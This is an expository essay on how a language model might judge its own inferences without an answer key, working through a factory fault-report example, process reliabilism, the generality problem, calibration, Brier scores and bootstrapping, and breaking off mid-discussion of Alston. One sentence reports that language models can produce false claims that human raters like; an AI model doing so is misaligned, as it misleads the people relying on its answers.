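# Reliability, coherence, formal validity and predictive success as standards for a machine's own inferences when no answer key exists

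## The problem: judging inferences without an answer key

An inference is a step from premises, data or a question to a conclusion that the reasoner then holds or acts on. A doctor makes one when diagnosing a disease from symptoms, and a language model makes one when answering a question. People usually test how well a system infers by comparing its conclusions with answers they already know to be right. An oracle is anything outside the system that can settle whether a conclusion is right, such as an answer key, an expert or a measurement. A gold label is an answer that comes from an oracle and that everyone then treats as correct.

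Software testers use the word "oracle" in much the same sense. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour on a given input, and points out that without an automatic oracle a human has to decide. For many inferences, no human can decide either. Epistemology (the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief), probability theory and logic offer four standards that a system could apply to its own conclusions in such cases: a record of past accuracy, coherence with its other beliefs, formal validity, and success in predicting later events.

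### A hundred fault reports

Suppose a factory gives a language model 100 machine fault reports and asks it to infer the cause of each fault. Each report is a line or two that a technician typed after a repair. Report 17 reads "pump tripped, bearing hot, bearing replaced." The model infers that a misaligned shaft wore out the bearing, but a lack of grease would have led to the same report. The factory scrapped the old bearing months ago, and the technician has forgotten the job. The evidence for the other 99 faults is gone too, so nobody can confirm any of the causes.

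Real maintenance archives come close to this. Raj (2026) observes in *Plant Memory* that a typical export from a maintenance database lists the parts and their cost but rarely why the equipment failed. In *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs*, Malyi, Shek and Biscaya (2025) gave a language model 92 logs from a single turbine and asked for causal chains. It returned twelve. In one, technicians had replaced a rotation monitor, then an interface board, then the generator's encoder. Each repair had treated one part, but the model inferred that the whole measurement chain had been degrading. This diagnosis is plausible, but the paper classes it, like the rest of the output, as machine inference that experts have yet to validate.

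The factory case is the hardest because it has no oracle. In other cases the oracle is only late. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) studies a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for tomorrow and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. A late oracle can still be used to check the system's inferences, so the problem is what the system does while it waits.

An oracle may also cover only a sample. If the factory stripped down ten of its 100 machines, chosen at random, and found the inferred cause right in eight, it could estimate the share of correct causes for all 100. The estimate would be loose (the true share could be anywhere from roughly half to nearly all), and it wouldn't show which of the other 90 causes were wrong. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 16,316 maintenance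 records from 280 turbines. The first author then checked a balanced sample of 800 and approved 77.5% of the failure-mode outcomes, give or take 2.6 percentage points. But he compared the labels only with the technicians' text and the equipment details on file, and did not inspect any turbines. The check also left out the candidate causes the model had proposed, so despite the large sample, it does not show whether those causes were right.

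One way to get an answer key is to generate artificial data. Raj wrote a generator that produced 400 work orders for an invented factory, with hidden causes planted in them, so the correct answers were known from the start. On 28 diagnostic questions, the system's top-ranked cause was correct in 82.1% of cases, against 53.6% for a ranking that used only the recorded root-cause column. Raj calls the results optimistic.

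Gold labels can also be wrong. Malyi, Shek and Biscaya cite earlier work in which different groups of experts labelled the same maintenance data and got failure rates more than 300% apart. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models, which can learn human mistakes from human labels or produce false claims that human raters like. Some researchers have responded by training models without ground-truth labels. The models instead use self-generated labels, which are answers they produce and treat as if they were correct.

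### Four standards for one inference

Reliability is the share of true conclusions among those a method yields, or would yield, in a stated range of conditions. Applying this standard means judging an inference by the method that produced it. For report 17, the method's reliability is how often the model is right when it reads a short report about a pump and names a cause. The evidence for reliability is usually a track record, a list of past conclusions each marked true or false.

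Coherence has a weak form, consistency, and a strong form, mutual support. Consistency requires only that the model's conclusions do not contradict each other. The model would fail this standard if it attributed fault 17 to a misaligned shaft and then inferred from report 18, about the same pump on the same day, that the shaft was properly aligned. Mutual support also requires the conclusions to make each other more probable. For example, if the model infers misaligned shafts in this pump and three others installed by the same contractor, each of the four diagnoses makes the others somewhat more probable.

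An argument is formally valid if its form guarantees that true premises give a true conclusion. To meet this standard, the model would have to state premises such as "only a misaligned shaft leaves this pattern of wear" and "this bearing had that pattern", from which the cause follows. Predictive success depends on whether the predictions drawn from an inference come true. If the shaft is still misaligned, the new bearing should fail early too, say within three months, and the model can assign a probability to that failure and then see whether it happens.

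### Meeting a standard and knowing that one meets it

Suppose two factories have the same 100 reports but use different models. The first model identifies 90 of the causes correctly, and the second identifies 40. Only the first meets a demanding standard of reliability, but neither factory could tell this from its files, because each has just a list of plausible causes written in confident prose. A factory can also have good evidence that an unreliable model is reliable. This would happen if the factory with the second model stripped down ten machines and happened to pick ten of the 40 that the model got right.

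In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, the philosopher Alston shows how easily people confuse being justified in believing something with being justified in believing that this belief is justified. What justifies the first belief need not justify the second. His example is a passage by Keith Lehrer, who held that when something looks red to a person, they cannot justifiably conclude that it is red without information that the lighting is standard and their eyes are normal. Alston agrees that the conditions have to be right, but questions why the person must also know that they are. We often don't know how reliable the processes behind our beliefs are, so if justification required that knowledge, very few of our beliefs would be justified.

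So a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable source, even when nobody has shown that the source is reliable. This helps a theory of justified belief more than it helps the factory. Alston concedes that someone trying to determine whether they are really seeing a bear-print, or only seem to be, does need independent evidence about the circumstances. A manager deciding whether to realign every shaft in the building faces that higher-level question, and so does a system that audits its own conclusions. For every standard, then, whether an inference meets it and whether the system has any evidence that it does are separate questions, and both matter.

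### The problem of the criterion

Getting that evidence involves a circular problem. The factory would like to test candidate methods of diagnosis on faults whose causes it knows, but it needs a good method of diagnosis to know the causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces the puzzle to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and states its general form as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell which are true? Answering either seems to require answering the other first. Chisholm, who did most to revive the problem, ranked it in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) among the most important and most difficult in philosophy.

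Chisholm recognised three responses. A particularist starts from particular truths and uses them to pick methods. In the factory, that might mean taking the few faults that no one disputes, such as the pump that a forklift hit, and keeping whichever method gets those right. A methodist starts from a method, perhaps the manufacturer's diagnostic manual, and accepts whatever causes it yields. The sceptic holds that neither question can be answered without first answering the other, so neither can be answered. Chisholm thought that all three beg the question, because each assumes what the other two deny. He still preferred particularism, because it at least lets inquiry make progress, but said that the problem has no solution. Robert Amico objected that this gives no independent reason to choose particularism over its rivals. That seems fair, since Chisholm's chief argument for it was that we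 do know many things.

Later writers added other options, including reflective equilibrium. In this method, you start with some judgements about cases and some about methods, and revise both until they fit together in the best overall explanation. A factory is using it when it drops a diagnostic rule that leads to an absurd diagnosis of the forklift pump, then drops an old diagnosis because a well-tried rule contradicts it.

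An oracle gets the factory out of this circle by supplying known truths from outside. This works only for someone who already trusts the oracle, and that trust needs its own justification, as the experts whose figures lay 300% apart show. Without an oracle, it is tempting to treat the model's own diagnoses as the known truths and test the model against them, which epistemologists call bootstrapping.

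### Updating odds

Three pieces of arithmetic recur in what follows. The first turns evidence into a change of probability. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false; *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines it this way for a test result in patients with and without a disease. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the rule that joins the two:

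posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 20% of hot-bearing faults in this factory come from misaligned shafts. A technician notes strong vibration in 60% of those cases and in 15% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. A report that mentions vibration therefore moves the odds of misalignment from 1:4 to 4:4, and the probability from 20% to 50%. The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both. For example, *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* converts odds of 3:4 into 3/7, about 0.43. A ratio below 1 makes the claim less likely. The example medical test in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* has a ratio of 10.3 for a positive result and 0.3 for a negative one. Starting from 20%, a positive result would raise the probability to about 72%, and a negative one would lower it to about 7%.

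Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 should barely change a conclusion, however alarming it looks. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examines a software system into which testers had injected faults, so the true causes were on record. Standard processing flagged two components for slow responses in 97–98% of fault-free time windows. Even if the flag appeared every time one of them was faulty, its likelihood ratio for "faulty" against "no fault" would be at most 1/0.97, or 1.03. The two components were the root cause in only 7–14% of incidents. A model given only the flag, and not how often it appears when the system is healthy, has no way to discount it.

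But this arithmetic depends on the 60% and the 15%, which presumably came from past faults whose causes someone had established. A factory without an oracle has no such faults to count.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In Dawid's definition, a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Suppose the factory's model gives each of 40 diagnoses a 70% probability of being right. It is calibrated at that level if 28 of them (70%) are right, and overconfident if only 20 (50%) are.

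Stated confidence alone is not evidence of calibration. In the wind-turbine archive, Malyi and colleagues accepted a label only when the model rated its own confidence as High and raised no flag for human review, and they warn that this rating is "not a calibrated probability of correctness". Asking forecasters whether they are calibrated doesn't help either. Dawid proved that a forecaster who sees each outcome before the next forecast, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, regardless of the record so far. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) covers the case without feedback, which is the factory's situation. In that case, an assessor expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if the assessor regards those events as independent. In both results, the expectation follows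 from the forecaster's own assumptions.

Calibration is also easy to achieve. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, as Dawid notes, but says nothing specific about tomorrow. The Brier score distinguishes such forecasts from more informative ones. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it, for claims that turn out either true or false, as the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A diagnosis given 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while one given 50% scores 0.25 either way.

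Suppose two models estimate the probability that a misaligned shaft caused the fault in each of the 100 reports, and that misalignment caused 20 of the faults. Model A gives 20% for every report. Model B gives 80% for 20 reports, of which 16 are true cases, and 5% for the other 80, of which four are. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Model B has a better Brier score (0.07 against 0.16, where lower is better) because it gives higher probabilities to the reports where misalignment is more common.

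The score comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to announce something other than what they believed. In the paper's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so these figures are double the modern ones, and the original scale runs to 2.) Forecasters minimize their expected penalty under this rule by reporting what they believe. On the modern scale, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for rounding it down to zero.

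Both measures need the column of ones and zeros, which only an oracle can fill in. If a model fills it in from its own answers and is certain of all of them, it will get a perfect Brier score of 0 on the 100 reports, whether or not those answers are correct.

### What to ask of each standard

The same three questions apply to reliability, coherence, formal validity and predictive success. First, if the diagnosis in report 17 meets the standard, does that make the diagnosis true, more probable, or neither? Second, can the system check that it meets the standard using only the 100 reports, its own conclusions and its own calculations? Third, how can a wrong inference meet the standard, such as a diagnosis of "misaligned shaft" when the bearing was in fact ruined by a lack of grease?

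## Reliability: being right often enough

If 90% of the causes the factory's model names from short pump reports are correct, and nothing sets report 17 apart from the rest, its diagnosis of fault 17 has a 90% chance of being true. Reliability is therefore directly linked to truth. But it is a property of the method, and a reliable method still produces wrong conclusions, in this case one in ten.

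### Goldman's theory

The best-known philosophical version of this standard is process reliabilism, which Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He observed that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning the process's tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Justification therefore comes in degrees. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing they saw one than someone who glimpsed it far away. Goldman set no exact threshold for justification, but he didn't require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false.

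Faultless reasoning from false premises can end in a false conclusion, so Goldman requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are true. For a conclusion to be justified, the premises must be justified too. The factory's model might be excellent at inferring causes from symptoms and still misdiagnose fault 17 because the technician wrote "bearing hot" about the wrong pump.

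Long chains of reasoning are a problem for this standard because, as Goldman concedes in a note, a series of fairly reliable processes may be very unreliable as a whole. If a model reasons in five steps and gets each one right 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones were right, it gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Goldman answers that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such chains. That may be enough for the ordinary notion, but a system that reasons in many steps has to apply the standard to the whole chain.

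The theory also needs an exception for beliefs that a person already has good reason to doubt. In Goldman's example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and later developed false memories of that year. Jones has every reason to trust them but goes on believing his memories, which are genuine. Memory is reliable, yet Jones no longer seems justified. Goldman therefore added a no-defeaters condition: a belief is justified only if the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up, had he used that process too. He meant processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, not gathering more. If report 16 records that a fitter checked the shaft's alignment the day before the fault, a model that ignores the report fails this condition, however good its track record. A system can at least look for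 such evidence without an oracle, since the evidence is already in the files.

### What happened and what would have happened

Goldman's word "tendency" could mean how often a process is actually right, or how often it would be right in conditions that might have occurred. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* illustrates the difference with an example. A man blind from birth gains perfect eyesight through surgery. He wakes up, sees a lifelike stuffed cat, hears meowing nearby, believes that the cat is real and dies of fright. His eyesight produced only one belief, which was false, but nobody would conclude that his eyesight was unreliable.

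The opposite case is more dangerous for a factory. Suppose a model answers "misaligned shaft" to every report, and the first 50 faults it sees all happen to come from misaligned shafts. Its actual frequency of truth is 100%, but it will be wrong the first time a fault comes from a lack of grease. Goldman left the choice between the two readings open, because people ordinarily assume that the frequencies are about the same. Alston, whom Conee and Feldman quote in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), made the range of conditions explicit by defining a reliable process as one that would mostly lead to true beliefs across the many kinds of situation that people usually meet. A track record is direct evidence only about what happened, and it supports a claim about what would have happened to the extent that the past cases covered the same range.

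### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not enough for justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) retells his example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, yet he seems unjustified in holding it. The no-defeaters condition doesn't obviously help, because Norman has no contrary evidence to overlook.

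Some reliabilists accept that Norman is justified, or at least that he knows where the President is. They can point to chicken-sexers, who reliably tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. Many people would credit them with knowledge. Goldman later tried to explain the intuition that Norman is unjustified. He proposed that people keep a mental list of processes they consider reliable and call a belief justified if its source is on the list or closely resembles something on it. Clairvoyance doesn't qualify, so Norman's belief strikes them as unjustified. This explains how people use the word "justified", but it leaves open whether they are right to withhold it from Norman.

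Goldman's 1988 distinction between strong and weak justification is more useful here. A belief is strongly justified if its source is in fact reliable, and weakly justified if it comes from a process that the believer's community considers reliable and the believer has no reason to doubt. Beliefs from astrology, which is unreliable, can be weakly justified in a community that trusts it. Norman's belief is strongly but not weakly justified. The same is true of a model's diagnoses if it gets 90 of 100 causes right in a factory that has no evidence of its accuracy. Reliability makes these conclusions likely to be true, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to rely on them. Anyone who accepted all the model's diagnoses would be right nine times in ten, but Norman has no way to tell his own position from that of a man whose hunches are worthless.

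### The deceived subject

The converse objection is that reliability isn't necessary for justification. If an evil demon fed people false perceptions indistinguishable from ours, they would reason as well as we do from the same experiences, but almost all their beliefs about their surroundings would be false. If our perceptual beliefs are justified, theirs seem to be too, even though the processes that produce them are unreliable. Similarly, if someone tampered with every sensor in the factory, the model would draw sensible conclusions from the readings, but all of them would be wrong.

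Some replies keep the victims justified by changing where reliability is assessed. Juan Comesaña distinguishes reliability in the victim's world from reliability in ours, where perception is reliable. Others, including Peter Graham, judge a process by how it performs in the conditions normal for its use, which for perception do not include demons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these philosophers have yet to fully explain what "normal conditions" are. Other replies deny that the victims are justified but allow that their beliefs may be blameless or, as Jack Lyons points out, that their inferences may be conditionally reliable.

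Lyons's point suits the model with the false sensors best, because it separates how well the model reasons from whether its conclusions are true, and the factory might want to know both. The model's reasoning is good, since it would mostly reach true conclusions from true readings. Its conclusions are still false, and calling them justified would not fix the factory's pumps. The model could check every step of its reasoning and find no error, because the error is in the readings.

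### Which figure applies to one inference?

A single inference is either right or wrong. A success rate such as 90% can only describe a type of process that occurs many times, and every inference belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman call the difficulty of choosing between them the generality problem. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. She has used vision, and she has identified a tree by the shape of its leaves. She has also classified a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane), which people generally do badly. These types have very different success rates, and reliabilism cannot be applied to Smith's belief until someone picks one.

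Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about machine faults. Of these, 865 concern common machines and 135 concern rare ones.

| Type of question | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 865 | 839 | 97% |
| Rare | 135 | 81 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The model infers the cause of a fault in a rare machine. Its conclusion can accurately be described as coming from a process that is right 92% of the time or from one that is right 60% of the time. If the threshold is 90%, the inference passes under the first description and fails under the second.

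A type can be too broad or too narrow. Using 92% for everything treats routine and shaky answers as equally reliable, although two thirds of the model's errors (54 of 80) are on the rare machines. Richard Feldman called this the no-distinction problem. Narrowing the type further, to this machine with this fault on this date, eventually leaves one case, whose "reliability" is 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Feldman called this the single-case problem.

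Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must pick process types by a general principle instead of case by case, its verdicts must be plausible, and it must stay true to reliabilism. The last condition rules out types such as "belief based on adequate evidence", which rely on a judgement about the evidence. They thought the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak".

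James Beebe's proposal comes closest to settling the machine example. He first restricts the candidates to processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure in the same kind of cognitive system. He then takes the broadest class that contains the inference and that no further factor divides into parts with different success rates. This rules out the 92% figure, because rarity divides the questions, and leaves 60% unless something else divides the rare ones. Something else usually will. For example, the model may do better on rare machines when the report is long, and better still when it mentions vibration. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that the procedure either fails to yield a single type or reduces reliability to truth. Even if it worked, finding the divisions would require cases with known answers.

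Lyons instead draws on psychology and defines the relevant type as the complete procedure that produced the belief, together with the values of any variables that affect the processing in a lawlike way, such as the lighting when someone recognises an object by sight. A language model runs the same program on common and rare questions, so its reliability is 92% if we consider only the program. The table doesn't show how training has shaped the model's processing of unfamiliar machines, so we can't tell from it whether rarity counts as one of the variables.

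Olsson relies on how people ordinarily classify things. When people name objects, they strongly tend to agree on terms of middling generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". In one experiment by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, at least 530 of 540 responses agreed. Martin Jönsson found similar agreement when people watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and described how the characters had reached them. But agreement on a label doesn't make the label informative. Most people would probably say that "the AI worked it out", which gives the 92% figure again. Conee and Feldman make the same complaint about "brief and hasty scanning", which can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

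Diagnosis may be an especially hard case. In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch argues that when someone reaches a belief by a complex inference to the best explanation, no type of process gives the intuitively correct verdict. Diagnosing a fault from vibration, heat, repair history and a contractor's habits is an inference of this kind.

Some reliabilists reply that everyone has this problem. Michael Bishop argues that it arises for any theory on which a person can be justified by knowing that they used a reliable form of reasoning. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, answers Bishop and describes a version of the problem specific to process reliabilism. Even if Bishop is right, a factory manager facing a rare fault still has to choose between the 92% and 60% figures.

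Mark Heller's suggestion that the context of evaluation helps to fix the type is the most practical. A manager deciding whether to buy the model for all the factory's questions should use the 92% figure. An engineer about to act on one answer about a rare machine should use 60%, or the figure for a still narrower class if one exists. The system must be able to recognise the class before it knows the answer. "Questions about rare machines" qualifies because the report names the machine, but "faults with rare causes" doesn't, because a model that mistakes a rare fault for a common one will also put it in the wrong class.

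### Models and conditions that change

Reliability also varies over time. Weather forecasts are better now than they were 20 years ago, so the reliability of forming beliefs from them depends on which years one counts. Frise (2018) argues in *The reliability problem for reliabilism* that every plausible choice of period has implausible consequences, a difficulty now known as the temporality problem. Tolly replied in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* that Frise's argument depends on controversial premises or revives older disputes, and so gives no new reason to reject reliabilism.

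The period over which reliability is measured matters a great deal when developers update a model. Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions and was right on 92% of them. After an update it answers 100 more and gets 70 right. Its lifetime record is now 91.8%, which hides a serious decline. Counting only the last ten answers would pick up the change but would also produce false alarms by chance. A sensible remedy is to treat each version as a separate process with its own record, but then users have little evidence about the new version after each update.

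A model's overall reliability can change even when the model doesn't, because the questions can change. If the factory buys rare machines until they account for half its questions, the overall figure falls from 92% to 78.5%, although the model is as good as before on each kind of question. The separate figures, 97% for common machines and 60% for rare ones, remain correct. They too would become inaccurate if the new machines broke down in ways that neither group had included.

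### What 200 checked cases can establish

An oracle that covers a sample lets us estimate the missing figure. Suppose the factory picks 200 of its model's diagnoses at random, has engineers strip down the machines, and finds that 180 diagnoses were correct. The estimated share of correct diagnoses is 90%. Its standard error, the typical error due to chance in sampling, is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200, or about 2.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share about 95% of the time.

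The interval is narrow because it is calculated from all 200 cases together. If 27 of them concern rare machines, and the model got 16 of those right, the same formula gives 59%, with an interval of roughly 41% to 78%. The engineer with a rare fault therefore has a more relevant but much less certain figure. The same is true of any narrower class, and the narrowest may have no checked cases at all.

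The calculation also assumes that the 200 cases were drawn at random from the cases to which the factory applies the result. If engineers could inspect only the machines whose broken parts were still in the storeroom, the interval applies only to faults of that kind. It doesn't cover next year's machines or a new version of the model. Durán gives a medical example in *Beyond transparency* (2025). IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best judgement. Agreement with clinicians is an imperfect test of truth, but a mismatch that large is a reason not to assume that a system's record in one place will hold in another.

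Using the model's own answers to fill in the 200 verdicts would be bootstrapping. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives the example of a driver who tests a fuel gauge against its own readings.

### Computational reliabilism

People often trust instruments whose individual readings they cannot check. Durán's computational reliabilism applies this idea to algorithms. On his account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if the algorithm that produced it is reliable, and nobody has to trace how the algorithm reached it. Reliability here means the algorithm's propensity to give true outputs. A track record alone does not establish that propensity, and the evidence for it comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators.

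He sorts these into three types. Technical indicators include validation against data, low error rates and tolerance of changed conditions. Scientific indicators concern whether the algorithm properly uses established concepts, theories and expert knowledge. Social indicators include debate, replication and testing by the relevant community. For the factory's model, this might mean a good score on faults with known causes, a sound treatment of how bearings wear, and engineers who regularly challenge its diagnoses. Durán compares this with the microscope, which people trust because of the laws of optics used to build it, the skill of its users and a community able to reject a bad observation.

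The scientific and social indicators are there because accuracy alone can mislead. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them from everyone else. They reported a score of 0.954, which Durán reads as about 95% correct. The score is actually the area under a curve, which measures how often the network ranks a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other, not the share of right answers. When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had learned something real about the photographs. Durán still judges it unreliable, because it had no connection to any research on crime and because a researcher's choices of data and settings can manufacture high accuracy.

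Durán's verdict on the network is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his theory. If the network were right about 95% of new faces in all the relevant conditions, it would be reliable by his own definition, with or without a theory of crime. The missing theory matters as evidence that the accuracy would not last. The indicators are therefore evidence of reliability and cannot replace it. Durán grants that no set of them guarantees reliability, and leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict.

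Paul Humphreys raised a different worry, about errors too rare to affect the success rate but serious enough to destroy trust. One such error caused the Ariane 5 rocket to destroy itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software that had an excellent record on Ariane 4, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket. The software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large to store as a 16-bit integer.

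*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) traces such errors to inadequate, incorrect or missing indicators. If face recognition worked well until people began wearing masks, we should suspend trust in the algorithm until the old conditions return or someone adapts it, but we need not discard it. Durán suggests checking whether a serious error was a fluke by running the algorithm again under similar conditions, since an identical error points to a systematic fault. But this test only works once someone has recognised the output as an error. If nobody can check a model's diagnosis, getting the same diagnosis again doesn't show whether it is correct, because the model could be repeating a mistake.

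### Users and stakes

Schmidt and Blatt object that Durán attaches reliability to the wrong thing. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026), they argue that the process leading to a person's belief includes what the person does with the output. Their main example is a rescue robot that draws radiation maps for the police. The map covers only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could think a contaminated laboratory is safe, while a trained officer would not.

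A technician who accepts every answer from the factory's model will be right 92% of the time. Another who uses the same model but accepts only its answers about common machines, and sends the rest for inspection, will be right about 97% of the time on the answers she accepts. Schmidt and Blatt agree that the computer's own success rate still matters, and for a system that acts on its conclusions without a human, it may be the only rate.

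They also argue that the threshold for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. A rate of 92% might be enough for ordering a spare bearing but not for restarting a machine that could kill someone. Philosophers disagree about whether practical stakes can affect justification itself. It seems simpler to say that the model is 92% reliable in both cases and that the second decision requires a higher rate. This leads to the same precautions and keeps the estimate separate from the decision.

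Most users cannot make this assessment alone. Schmidt and Blatt would give the task to certifiers. These institutions would test the system together with its users, and its developers would give them a list of the main design choices and known problems. A certifier is a kind of oracle for the method as a whole, but it may never see the particular inference a user has to judge.

### Stated confidence

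When a model gives a diagnosis a probability of 80%, it is in effect estimating how often it is right in similar cases. We can't tell from that number which cases count as similar, so the generality problem returns. A model that assigns 92% to each of the 1,000 answers in the table is perfectly calibrated overall, yet it is right on only 60% of the rare machines. A model that assigns 97% to answers about common machines and 60% to answers about rare ones is calibrated on both groups and much more useful to the engineer.

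People may also read more into the number than it supports. Schmidt and Blatt illustrate this with a robot that labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may take the label as beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt do not measure how often such labels are wrong.

The 200 checked cases could provide that measurement. Suppose the model assigned 99% confidence to 120 of them and was right in 112, and assigned 80% confidence to the other 80 and was right in 68. In the 99% group it was right only 93% of the time, a shortfall far too large to be chance, so the factory should treat "99%" as about 93% in similar cases. In the 80% group it was right 85% of the time, and chance could explain that difference.

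Without checked cases, the model's stated confidence comes from the same system whose reliability is in question. Asking the model for the probability that its diagnosis in report 17 is correct may still help, if it tends to give lower probabilities for harder reports. But if the model misclassifies an unusual lack of grease as an ordinary case of misalignment, that error can produce both the wrong diagnosis and a high probability for it.

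## Using a method's own outputs to show that it is reliable

Vogel, who published the fuel-gauge example in 2000, calls the driver Roxanne. Her gauge works well, but she has no evidence for or against this. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full, and she notes that the reading matches the contents. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has ten readings, all marked correct, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

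Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne isn't entitled to this conclusion, because she never compared the gauge with anything else, such as a dipstick. It is harder to say where she went wrong. On Goldman's theory, every step looks justified. Her eyesight, deduction and forming beliefs from a working gauge are all reliable, and generalising from a long record usually is too. The no-defeaters condition also doesn't rule out her conclusion. As Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), a reliabilist can hardly treat a mere lack of evidence that the gauge works as a reason to doubt it.

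### Which premise to reject

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, sets out the argument in five lines:

1. Roxanne is justified in believing on day one that the tank is full.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was right on day one.
3. If so, she is justified in believing that it made no errors in ten days.
4. If so, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.
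5. Therefore she is justified in believing that it is reliable.

James Van Cleve is one of the few philosophers who would accept line 5. Everyone else has to reject one of the first four.

Line 2 depends on closure, the principle that if someone is justified in believing some things, and can tell that another thing follows from them, they have justification for believing that too. "The gauge reads full" and "the tank is full" together entail that the reading is right. Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge rejects closure, and James Pryor told Barnett that he would reject it too. One way to reject it is to say that justification depends on which alternatives someone is considering. When Roxanne asks how much fuel she has, she considers only cases in which the gauge matches the tank. When she asks whether the gauge works, she has to consider mismatches too, and her earlier justification no longer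 covers them. But then Roxanne may believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, yet remain undecided about whether the two agree. Barnett finds it hard to see how that could be reasonable.

Someone who rejects line 3 would say that Roxanne is justified in believing each reading but not all ten together, because small risks add up. In the same way, an author can be justified in every claim in a long book and still expect it to contain a mistake somewhere. But with only ten readings, the combined risk is still small. A good gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of being right ten times in a row. A broken gauge that shows one of five levels at random has about a one in ten million chance. These figures are also a reason not to reject line 4, because if Roxanne may believe that her gauge has a perfect ten-day record, she can't seriously doubt that it is reliable.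 Hilary Kornblith rejects a version of line 4 for typical cases of bootstrapping, and Barnett thinks that Jonathan Weisberg's view fits most naturally with rejecting it too.

Titelbaum shows that the final generalisation can't be the only problem. Suppose Roxanne already knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she may believe a single reading, she can deduce that the gauge is always right, without generalising.

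That leaves line 1, which Barnett rejects. In his view Roxanne shouldn't have believed even the first reading.

### Alston's track record for perception

William Alston had already discussed the same kind of reasoning in 1986, applied to sense perception. Imagine a diary in which each entry records a belief based on the senses and then whether it was true: "At noon I saw a cup on the table, and there was a cup on the table." After a thousand entries, the writer concludes that perception is reliable, even though the writer also used perception to fill in the second half of each entry.

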